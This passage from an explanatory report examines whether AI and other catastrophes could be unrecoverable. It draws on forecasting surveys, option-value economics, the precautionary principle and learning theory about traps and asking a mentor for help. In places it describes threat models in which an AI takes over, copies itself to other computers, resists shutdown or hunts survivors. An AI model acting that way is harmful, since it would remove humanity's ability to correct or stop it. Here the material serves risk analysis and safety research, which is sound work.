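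Rose Hadshar and the institute published the results for AI with comparable figures for other risks. The experts' medians for events with any cause come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The last column is the second probability divided by the first.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12 percent | 3 percent | 25 percent |
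| AI, superforecasters | 2.13 percent | 0.38 percent | 18 percent |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4 percent | 0.074 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8 percent | 0.01 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1 percent | 0.0018 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Any cause, experts | 20 percent | 6 percent | 30 percent |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9 percent | 1 percent | 11 percent |

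The experts and superforecasters disagree much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is than about what share of such catastrophes would end in extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

Superforecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be about ten times as likely to end in extinction. One plausible reason is that a hostile AI system might search for survivors, which bombs and viruses don't do. Some forecasters in the tournament thought an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Others answered that it might kill them without trying to, by using up resources they need or making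 the planet too cold to live on.

The share also rises over time. Among superforecasters, it is about 1 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 4 percent for one by 2050. Among experts, it rises from 6 to 22 percent. Both groups therefore expect that if an AI catastrophe happens soon, it would very probably leave survivors, who might be able to prevent the next one.

None of these forecasts has much of a track record. Nobody will know the answers for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts. Participants who were best at this tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of experts by this measure, only five people, gave a 3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.24 percent chance of extinction, so extinction made up only 8 percent of the catastrophe risk.

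The Forecasting Research Institute updated the catastrophe figure in its 2026 survey. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute reports no separate forecast for extinction. Some participants doubted that harm would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

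Experts also seem to regard a global AI catastrophe as a different kind of event from an ordinary accident, such as an AI takeover. They give a 62 percent chance by 2050 of the smaller event, which may kill as few as 50 people, and a 1 to 5 percent chance of one that kills 16 million times as many. If both events came from the same power law, its α would be only about 0.2 to 0.3, lower than any of the estimates for cyber losses. With the exponent of 0.63 that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to wars, the chance of the larger event by 2050 would be about 0.003 percent. Two forecasts can't determine a curve, but it seems less likely that experts expect an extraordinarily heavy tail of accidents.

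### What the gap implies about recovery

The chance of a catastrophe minus the chance of extinction is roughly the chance of a catastrophe that leaves at least 5,000 people alive. For the AI experts in 2022, this difference is 9 percentage points. It includes events that kill one person in ten and events that leave only several thousand people in scattered groups, so it is not the same as the chance of a catastrophe followed by recovery.

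Suppose a fraction r of the catastrophes in the gap lead to recovery, and let u be the chance of an unrecoverable harm that kills less than a tenth of humanity, such as a bloodless takeover. The total chance of unrecoverable harm is then

e + (1 − r)(c − e) + u.

With the experts' medians and a u of zero, this comes to 3.9 percent if nine in ten of these catastrophes lead to recovery, and 7.5 percent if half of them do. The tournament did not ask about r or u. The gap therefore limits how much catastrophe followed by recovery the experts can expect, but the chance of extinction is only the minimum for unrecoverable harm. (A ratio or difference of two medians is also only approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

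Broader definitions are meant to cover r and u in one number. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Hadshar compares with the tournament's, counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and puts the chance of this from AI at 10 percent by 2120. That is more than three times the tournament experts' figure for extinction, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from his definition and how much from greater pessimism about AI. Popular usage is even looser. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people in the AI industry often state their estimates as a "p(doom)". Some use this to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both say 10 percent may therefore disagree about how likely it is that anyone would survive to rebuild.

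## Harms with no recovery

Whether survivors could rebuild depends on what they have lost, what they still have and whether the cause of the disaster is still active. A loss that is permanent for one person may be only a setback for society.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Some losses are permanent in principle. No amount of money or effort can reverse a death or restore a burnt file that nobody copied.

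Other losses are permanent because reversing them would cost more than anyone is willing to pay. The main example in *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, is a forest that could be converted to farmland. A forest replanted later might look the same but would differ ecologically, and recreating any species that died out with the original would be extremely expensive, if possible at all.

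A loss may also be unrecoverable only in the sense that it outlasts the decision at hand. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets. Fishing boats have few other uses, so an owner who buys too many is stuck with them until they wear out. The mistake is permanent for the owner's purposes, but a government planning for the next fifty years can ignore it.

New technology can sometimes reverse a loss that seemed permanent. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it charred a library of scrolls at Herculaneum so badly that people who later tried to unroll them often destroyed them. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from scrolls that are still rolled up.

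Showing that a loss is permanent is hard. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A century after the Black Death, for example, an observer who looked only at England's population could easily have mistaken the loss for a permanent one. A claim of permanence therefore needs a reason why recovery will remain impossible.

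### Who has to recover

A death is final for the person who dies, but society continues and may learn from it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read, Douady et al., 2014) uses this point to answer critics who say that a society afraid of ruin would forbid people to cross the road. A pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment does not cause everyone else to do the same and, if anything, makes others more careful. Similarly, bankruptcy can end a company while its competitors take over its customers and avoid its mistakes.

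A claim that a harm is unrecoverable is incomplete unless it specifies who would have to recover. If a faulty AI system corrupted all of a hospital's records, that hospital might have to close for good, but other hospitals could keep paper copies from then on. They could not do this if the same fault had closed every hospital at once.

### Absorbing states and the recovery threshold

A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing, but one who loses all of it has to stop. If he has no way to get more, he is in an absorbing state, meaning one that cannot be left. Ruin is entry into an absorbing state that ends all further tries. Whether a state is absorbing can depend on outside help, because a gambler with a job can earn a new stake. A ruined country may have neighbours who can help it recover, but there is nobody outside humanity to help if all of humanity is ruined.

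The recovery threshold, R, is the size of loss beyond which a society does not recover. Taleb and colleagues illustrate such a threshold with a coffee cup on a table. Millions of earthquakes happen each year, and nearly all of them at most make the cup wobble, but one large earthquake would break it. The effects of the small shocks do not add up. If they did, the cup would have broken long ago.

Societies need time between shocks to recover. Suppose a disaster weakens a society, and in each later year it has a 20 percent chance of recovering fully and a 1 percent chance of suffering a second shock that ruins it. About one disaster in 21 then ends in ruin. If the yearly chance of recovery doubles to 40 percent, the figure falls to about one in 41, even though disasters and later shocks are as frequent as before.

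R can also fall without anyone noticing. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* discusses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the chance of one abrupt event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up as connected systems grow weaker, until they collapse from a shock they would once have survived.

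Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash over several decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so few banks failed and regulators had little warning. Because the system's resilience (R) was falling, shocks did not have to become larger to do more damage. Hospitals, banks and power companies could create the same problem if they all came to depend on AI and stopped practising how to work without it. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and testing the resilience of the whole system, much as central banks use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

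### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversible decisions deserve extra caution when people expect to learn more. Fisher (1997) sets out the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In each of two periods, someone chooses whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, and its benefits are uncertain until the second period begins.

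The same model applies to a company deciding whether to release an AI system's weights now or in a year. Suppose an immediate release would bring $10 million of benefits in the first year. In the second year, the released system would be either useful, with benefits of $100 million, or dangerous, with losses of $80 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, and by the end of the first year the company will know from its tests which one is true.

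| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Never release | $0 |
| Release now | $20 million |
| Wait a year, then release only if the model is useful | $50 million |
| Release now, if the company could withdraw every copy after a year | $60 million |

A company that considered only the first two choices would release the model now. Waiting costs it $10 million of benefits but removes a 50 percent chance of losing $80 million. The last row shows that the company would have no reason to wait if it could withdraw every copy.

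Fisher's option value is the difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it. If the company waited but learned nothing, it would still release the model, with an expected benefit of $10 million, so the option value is $40 million. Immediate release would be the better choice only if the first-year benefit exceeded that amount. The OECD instead measures the gain from waiting over the best immediate decision, which is $30 million here.

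The option value is never negative, because the company can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

Waiting is better than an immediate release only if the tests give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Waiting is worth $32 million if they are right 80 percent of the time, but only $14 million if they are right 60 percent of the time, in which case the company should release now.

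The case for waiting before an irreversible step can fail when only taking the step would provide the information needed to judge it. Charlier shows this in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. An AI company can often avoid this problem by offering a model on its own servers before releasing the weights, since it can then watch how people use the model and withdraw it if necessary.

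The original results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to invest, irreversibility does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, the option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup.

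Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD notes that a government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it could not get back, but allows more warming, which it may not be able to reverse. Similarly, if a medical AI system is delayed, people it would have saved could die. And a company that waits to release a dangerous model keeps the option of avoiding harm only as long as nobody else releases an equally dangerous one.

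### The arithmetic of repeated risk

If the chance of ruin is p every year, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives the cumulative chance for two constant annual risks and two falling ones. In the last row, the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
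|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent every year | 1 percent | 9.5 percent | 63 percent | Certain |
| 1 percent every year | 9.6 percent | 63 percent | 99.996 percent | Certain |
| 1 percent, falling by a tenth each year | 6.3 percent | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent, divided by the number of the year | 2.9 percent | 5.1 percent | 7.2 percent | Certain |

Taleb and colleagues write that someone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin "will eventually go bust with probability 1". They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. This is correct if the risk stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 9.5 percent, however long the risk continues.

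Each year's risk is the chance of ruin that year for a society that has survived until then. Ruin is certain only if these yearly risks add up to infinity. In the third row, they add up to 10 percent. In the last row, the sum grows without limit, so ruin is eventually certain, but the chance of ruin would take nearly 10^30 years to reach one half. Even at a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would take about 6,900 years to reach one half, which is longer than recorded history.

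A falling risk can still be very dangerous. If the annual risk of an unrecoverable harm starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the chance that the harm ever happens is 64 percent. If the annual risk instead stays at 1 percent for ten years before falling at the same rate, the chance is about 17 percent, almost double what it would be if the fall began immediately. A steady fall also needs a cause, such as better safeguards or the end of the risky activity.

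Uncertainty about the annual risk also changes the total risk. Suppose an activity is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1 percent risk of ruin every year. The chance of ruin is then 32 percent over a century and never exceeds 50 percent.

### The precautionary principle

Precautionary principles are rules for acting before the evidence of harm is complete. In Taleb and colleagues' version, if people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until its proponents have shown that it is almost certainly safe. They reserve this rule for risks of ruin and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread, but not to vaccines or to nuclear power on a small scale, where an accident does only local damage.

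Their summary table contrasts harms that call for ordinary risk management with harms that call for precaution. The precautionary column lists heavy tails (which they call "fat tails"), systemic reach and irreversibility, along with other features such as being human-made. A second table leaves out irreversibility and classifies risks only by tail and reach. There, they reserve the precautionary principle for systemic risks with heavy tails, and count systemic risks with thin tails as "safe but calculated risks".

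The argument about ruin needs irreversibility, because a society that can recover can try again, and systemic reach, because a local harm ruins only part of the society. It does not need a heavy tail, as one of the paper's examples shows. The paper compares reckless innovation to Russian roulette, in which each pull of the trigger has only two possible outcomes, and its appendix puts distributions with two outcomes at the thin-tailed extreme. But someone who spins a six-chamber revolver before each of six pulls has a 67 percent chance of dying. If all of humanity had to play, the risk would be thin-tailed and systemic, and the paper's second table would class it as safe.

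A heavy tail can make ruin far more likely. Suppose ruin means a loss more than 50 times the average. Under an exponential law, about 2 losses in 10^22 are that large, compared with 1 in 10,000 under a power law with an α of 2. Taleb and colleagues may have combined the properties because they expect to see them together in practice. They argue that connections between systems both spread harm and make tails heavier. The properties often do occur together, but an all-or-nothing takeover attempt by AI systems would be systemic and irreversible without a heavy tail.

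They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, because they measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. By that measure, the loss of South Korea's G-Drive would be infinitely bad too, because the files will be missing forever. Infinite losses also bring back the problem of ranking options that all carry some risk. The arithmetic of repeated risk supports the principle better, because it doesn't depend on how bad anyone thinks ruin would be.

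A more difficult objection is that inaction can also be dangerous. Supporters of genetically modified crops say they could prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues reply that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and that hunger comes mainly from bad policies. They could consistently add that humanity can recover from a famine but not from ruin. That is a good answer if only one option carries a risk of ruin. But if advanced AI might either cause an unrecoverable disaster or prevent one, such as an engineered pandemic, the principle gives no way to choose.

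"The Precautionary Principle", a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, favours removing existing dangers over adding new technology, partly because nature has long avoided ruin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had criticised the belief that nature is benign. The paper replies that nature doesn't have to be benign, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. However, anyone able to examine this record must live on a planet where life survived, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems.

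The principle also doesn't specify how strong a suspicion has to be. Taleb and colleagues think people can often tell whether a harm could spread through a system without estimating its probability or knowing the technical details, just as they can analyse roulette without understanding carpentry. But those details determine whether an altered gene can spread to wild plants, or an AI system can copy itself to other computers.

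Vredenburgh raises another problem with using a precautionary principle to restrict AI, which is that many systems that each add very little risk can add a lot together. Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, and companies deploy 1,000 systems that each carry a chance of 1 in 100,000. Every system passes the test, but the total risk is about 1 percent, ten times the limit. Vredenburgh, who draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the principle doesn't determine whether to apply the limit to each system separately or to all of them together. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts they will consider the combined risk.

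Taleb and colleagues would take the wider view and consider the total risk, because they argue that one risk that looks reasonable makes the next look reasonable too. One way to do this is to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the systems. If the limit for 1,000 systems together were 1 in 1,000, each could carry a risk of about 1 in a million. This works in theory, but it requires someone with authority over every developer and a way to measure risks that small.

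### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define existential catastrophe in similar ways. As Sienicki and Sienicki summarise them, Bostrom's 2002 definition covers the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and any permanent, drastic reduction in its potential. Ord's 2020 definition treats extinction as one of several threats to humanity's long-term future. Both definitions require a permanent loss of future prospects, but not mass death. They therefore exclude a disaster that kills billions of people if the survivors eventually regain their prospects.

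The definitions differ in whose future they mention. Suppose AI systems replaced humanity and built a flourishing civilisation. This might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if the AI systems counted as intelligent life from Earth. Under Ord's definition, it would depend on whether "humanity" includes non-human successors. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential, but state that this assumes no successor would preserve the future that matters.

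A definition based on potential can also cover cases in which nobody is worse off than today. A society that kept its present standard of living but could never improve on it might have lost most of its potential. But a harm can be unrecoverable for one country without being an existential catastrophe for humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define an existential threat as a threat of full or partial extinction or of a serious loss of autonomy. In a response to their paper, Vredenburgh argues that such definitions should also cover wellbeing. If AI systems outcompeted people for resources, people might survive with lives so bad that the outcome was comparable to extinction. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions would include this outcome only if it were permanent.

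### How AI could make a harm unrecoverable

Sienicki and Sienicki describe three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation and the loss of human influence over the future. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no probability estimates. It is most useful for separating the steps each outcome requires, because people often present evidence for one step as evidence for all of them.

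In a typical path to extinction, an AI system fails or someone misuses it, the effects spread around the world, people fail to stop them, and then everyone dies. The last step is especially difficult to explain. People live in widely separated places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so even the destruction of every global institution would probably leave survivors. An argument for extinction has to include something that would kill those survivors too or leave them unable to have children, although in the second case they might have time to find a remedy.

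A harm can also be unrecoverable because the survivors lack the means to repair it. They would need knowledge, equipment, and enough communication and authority to bring them together. One failure can prolong another. If phone networks fail, for example, repair crews can't coordinate, so the networks stay down longer.

Backups may not help if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose a country has three emergency systems, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in about one in 1,000 crises. If all three also need a communications network that has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all of them is about 5 percent, roughly fifty times as high.

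Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why later generations could not rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recovery does not require today's institutions or technologies. One possible obstacle is that people have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. But survivors would find huge amounts of refined metal in abandoned cities, and perhaps libraries. Permanence seems harder to establish for collapse than for extinction, since survivors would have a very long time to try rebuilding.

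Better prevention can make an unrecoverable AI catastrophe less likely even as it raises the share of catastrophes that would be unrecoverable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and one in five would be unrecoverable, so the chance of an unrecoverable one is 2 percent. New safeguards then reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 3 percent, mostly by preventing the milder ones, so that half of those remaining would be unrecoverable. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe falls to 1.5 percent, although the unrecoverable share rises from 20 to 50 percent.

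The last way a harm can become unrecoverable is for its cause to persist and resist correction. A bomb explodes once, and then repairs can begin, but an AI system might keep doing damage while people tried to recover. In the earlier example of a weakened society, the chance of recovery was 20 percent a year and the chance of ruin was 1 percent, so one disaster in 21 would end in ruin. If a persistent cause lowered the chance of recovery to 2 percent a year, one in three would.

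People can often stop a dangerous AI system by turning it off if it runs on known computers. A shutdown can fail if people don't notice the danger in time, don't find every copy, or have no one with the authority to act across several companies and countries. It can also fail if a hospital or power company depends on the system so heavily that turning it off would cause another disaster. Even a successful shutdown does not undo what people and other machines have already done with the system's output.

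Dependence on AI can build up without any disaster. Organisations may hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until nobody has the skills or institutions to take them back. A small group could also use AI to make its rule permanent, which would be an unrecoverable harm even if nobody died.

People can delegate work to AI without becoming permanently dependent on it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can keep control if they retain the necessary expertise, maintain independent alternatives and test the procedures for switching to them. For example, a hospital could check whether it can still operate without its AI system by doing so for one day a year.

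## Which property defeats trial and error

An unrecoverable harm always breaks the fourth of the five conditions for trial and error, which requires that the society survive with the means to apply a correction. A heavy tail, a very large loss or a permanent loss does not by itself break any of the five, although each can make learning harder.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how a learner improves with experience, makes these claims more exact. Its simplest model is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own average reward, and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The learner's regret is the expected total reward from always picking the best option, minus the expected total from its actual picks. If the best machine pays $1 on average and another pays 90 cents, a learner who plays the worse one 200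 times has a regret of $20. Learning succeeds if regret per pick falls towards zero.

### Learning from heavy-tailed losses

As tails get heavier, learning slows long before it becomes impossible. The theory describes a tail by its moments, where the moment of order p is the average of the results' sizes, each raised to the power p. A finite mean therefore requires a finite moment of order 1, and a finite variance requires one of order 2. A power law has finite moments of every order below its exponent α. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, proved that learning still succeeds if some moment of order even slightly above 1 is finite.

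Plain averages are too unreliable for this because one huge result can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Bubeck and colleagues use more robust estimates, such as the truncated mean, which leaves out the most extreme results, and the median of means. To calculate a median of means, a learner with 900 results could split them into nine groups of 100, average each group and take the middle average, so that one enormous loss distorts only one of the nine averages.

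If the variance is finite, regret grows at the same rate as it would with thin tails, which Bubeck and colleagues found surprising. Learning slows when the variance is infinite. If moments are finite only up to order 1 + ε, the guaranteed error after n results shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)), so halving it takes 2^((1+ε)/ε) times as much data.

| Highest finite moment | Data needed to halve the error |
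|---|---|
| 2 (finite variance) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times |
| 1.01 | about 2.5 × 10^30 times |

Bubeck and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the slowdown, using pairs of options that almost always yield nothing. Restated as losses, one such pair would be two technologies that can each cause a loss of about 9.8 million, the first once in 49 million uses and the second once in 98 million. The first does twice as much harm on average, but people could use both millions of times without seeing either fail.

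The guarantee disappears as the order of the highest finite moment, 1 + ε, falls to 1. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, note that worst-case regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner may never improve. The standard methods also require ε and an upper limit on the moment as inputs, and nobody knows either number for a new technology. The paper proves that a method without these inputs can't match the standard methods' worst-case guarantee without some further assumption.

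At the mildest estimate for cyber losses, an α of 1.24, halving the error would take a little over 36 times as much data. Most of the other estimates are below 1, where the guarantee doesn't apply. A cap on losses makes every moment finite, so learning becomes possible again, but it can still be very slow. For an exponential distribution that starts at zero, it takes 100 events to bring the standard error of a plain average down to 10 percent of the mean. With an α of 0.5 and a smallest loss of 1, the same precision takes about 33,000 events if the cap is a million, and about a million events if the cap is a billion.

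However, people don't always need to know the mean. If a new valve halves the number of boiler explosions, engineers can see this by counting, without knowing the average damage. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) mentions median-based methods that work even if no moment is finite, provided that errors are symmetric. Losses from accidents are far from symmetric, so these methods are little help in estimating average harm.

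The bandit model also leaves out investigating why an accident happened, which is the most useful thing people do after one. A bandit learner receives only the size of each result. The inquiry into the Iberian blackout had only one event of that size to study but still found that the voltage limit was too high.

### When one try has an infinite expected cost

Exploration is much more dangerous if the expected loss from a single try is infinite. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), an agent sees a new situation in each round and chooses whether to act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while acting gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The possible loss grows with the situation's distance from those the agent knows well.

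If that distance has an infinite mean, an agent that acts in the first round without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have infinite expected regret. Every loss is still finite, and in the model the agent goes on to the next round whatever it has lost. The problem therefore comes from an infinite expected loss, although Liaw and Plaut describe it as irreparable damage. A heavy tail alone doesn't cause it, and they note that ordinary exploration remains valid with heavy tails as long as each action's expected reward is bounded.

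Their solution is an agent that acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and only where its evidence doesn't show that acting is harmful. If situations come at random from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret per round falls towards zero. But when the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can succeed, and the safest choice is never to act.

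### Exploration and traps

Irreversibility creates a different problem, even if every reward is small. Much of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates the alternative with a robot that can take a fast, dangerous route or a slower, safe one. Suppose the fast route pays $3 a trip but has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot before it is paid, and the safe route pays $2. The fast route is better for any single trip because it pays $2.97 on average. But a robot that always takes it earns only $297 on average before it is destroyed, and a robot on the safe route has earned more than that by its 149th trip.

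In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how traps affect asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

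The first step of the proof is to show that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 1,000 times with poor results. Nothing it has seen rules out an environment in which the next press brings the highest possible reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must press the button again, and the same is true after every further failure.

The second step is the arithmetic of repeated risk. If some course of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, and the opportunity to take it keeps coming back, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunity eventually disappears. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could nearly always find some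 way to destroy itself. (The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.)

This result does not mean every learner is doomed, because an agent can give up on being optimal in every possible environment. In another example from the paper, an agent can take a safe reward of one half or press a button that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The date may never come. Pressing once at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent presses at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the date will never come and should stop pressing, even though it may then miss a much larger reward.

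### Learning with a mentor

A learner can avoid some of these traps by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

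They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a discriminatory prison sentence. In this report's terms, such harms are irreversible but may be quite small. In the mathematics, however, the first one ends the attempt, as ruin would. The theorems therefore apply to a whole society only if the harm is unrecoverable.

The agent has to meet a much stricter standard than a learner in the bandit problem. A bandit learner that makes one mistake in every 1,000 rounds is doing very well. If each mistake carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the same error rate gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over 100,000 rounds. The agent's total regret therefore has to approach zero, not just its regret per round.

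Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks about only a tiny share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides a line of situations into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one. With 10,000 sections, the wrong action might carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that faced a million situations and asked 1,000 questions would have to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections. It would guess wrong about half the time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be at most about 1 in 77,000. Each mistake carries little risk, but the risks add up, and the agent can't tell which of its actions are mistakes.

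Two conditions together make learning possible. The first is that knowledge transfers between similar situations. Copying an action the mentor chose in one situation may be riskier in another than the mentor's own choice there, but only by an amount proportional to the distance between the situations. Transfer alone isn't enough, because the impossibility proof holds even with this condition. The second condition is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an ordinary learner to learn in a setting without catastrophes.

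In familiar situations, the agent then takes the action it thinks the mentor would take. It asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every case in which it has seen the mentor choose that action. As runs get longer, both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks fall towards zero. Its own results don't reveal the probability of catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers and doesn't need to fail in order to learn.

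Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn high rewards. They use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why such an agent needs help. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and without help or prior knowledge the agent can't tell which is which. They measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell still counts as failing, even if it acts as well as possible from then on.

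They acknowledge that their method is not ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent can reliably recognise an unfamiliar situation, which is a major unsolved problem. The agent may also have to ask a very large number of questions. If we ignore constant factors, their formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million rounds when situations differ in one respect, and about 530,000 when they differ in ten.

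### What could serve a society as a mentor

Humanity has no outside supervisor to ask about a new technology, but other countries, established practice, theory and small trials can each provide some of the guidance a supervisor would.

A country can learn from a disaster elsewhere if the harm stays local, as American regulators did with thalidomide. The drug, a sedative that many pregnant women took, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In the United States, an official named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and the drug was still not on sale there in late 1961, when doctors abroad connected it with severe birth defects.

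Established practice can be a safe guide even when nobody knows why it is safe. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be an expert. Cohen and colleagues note that it may avoid a dangerous series of actions merely because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. Similarly, farmers who have grown a crop for centuries have good evidence that growing it isn't ruinous, even if they can't explain why, but they have no such evidence about a crop that nobody has grown before.

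Theory can help with something entirely new. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Nobody could have safely investigated this by trial. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini with about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

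A small trial can guide full deployment if the two are similar enough. Updating 1,000 insulin pumps before updating two million would reveal a wrong dose, but might miss a fault that appears only when two million pumps contact the same server at once. Much of the dispute about AI alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, is about whether tests on weaker systems are similar enough to the deployment of more capable ones.

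Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build it. This is sensible advice for one surgical robot, since the hospital can keep using surgeons. But for a technology that might also prevent a disaster, the advice has the same problem as the precautionary principle, because not building the technology could allow that disaster to happen.

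### Three worlds with the same number of accidents

Imagine three worlds that each have 1,000 harmful events a year. The smallest possible loss is 1, and any single loss above the recovery threshold R of 1,000,000 ruins the society. In world A, losses follow a power law with an α of 1 and a cap of 100,000. World B has the same power law without the cap. In world C, each event has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin and otherwise causes a loss of 1.

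| World | Average yearly loss | Chance of ruin in a century | Chance that ten years bring no loss above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 11,500 | 0 | 100 percent |
| B | infinite | 9.5 percent | 90 percent |
| C | 1,000, apart from ruin | 9.5 percent | 99 percent |

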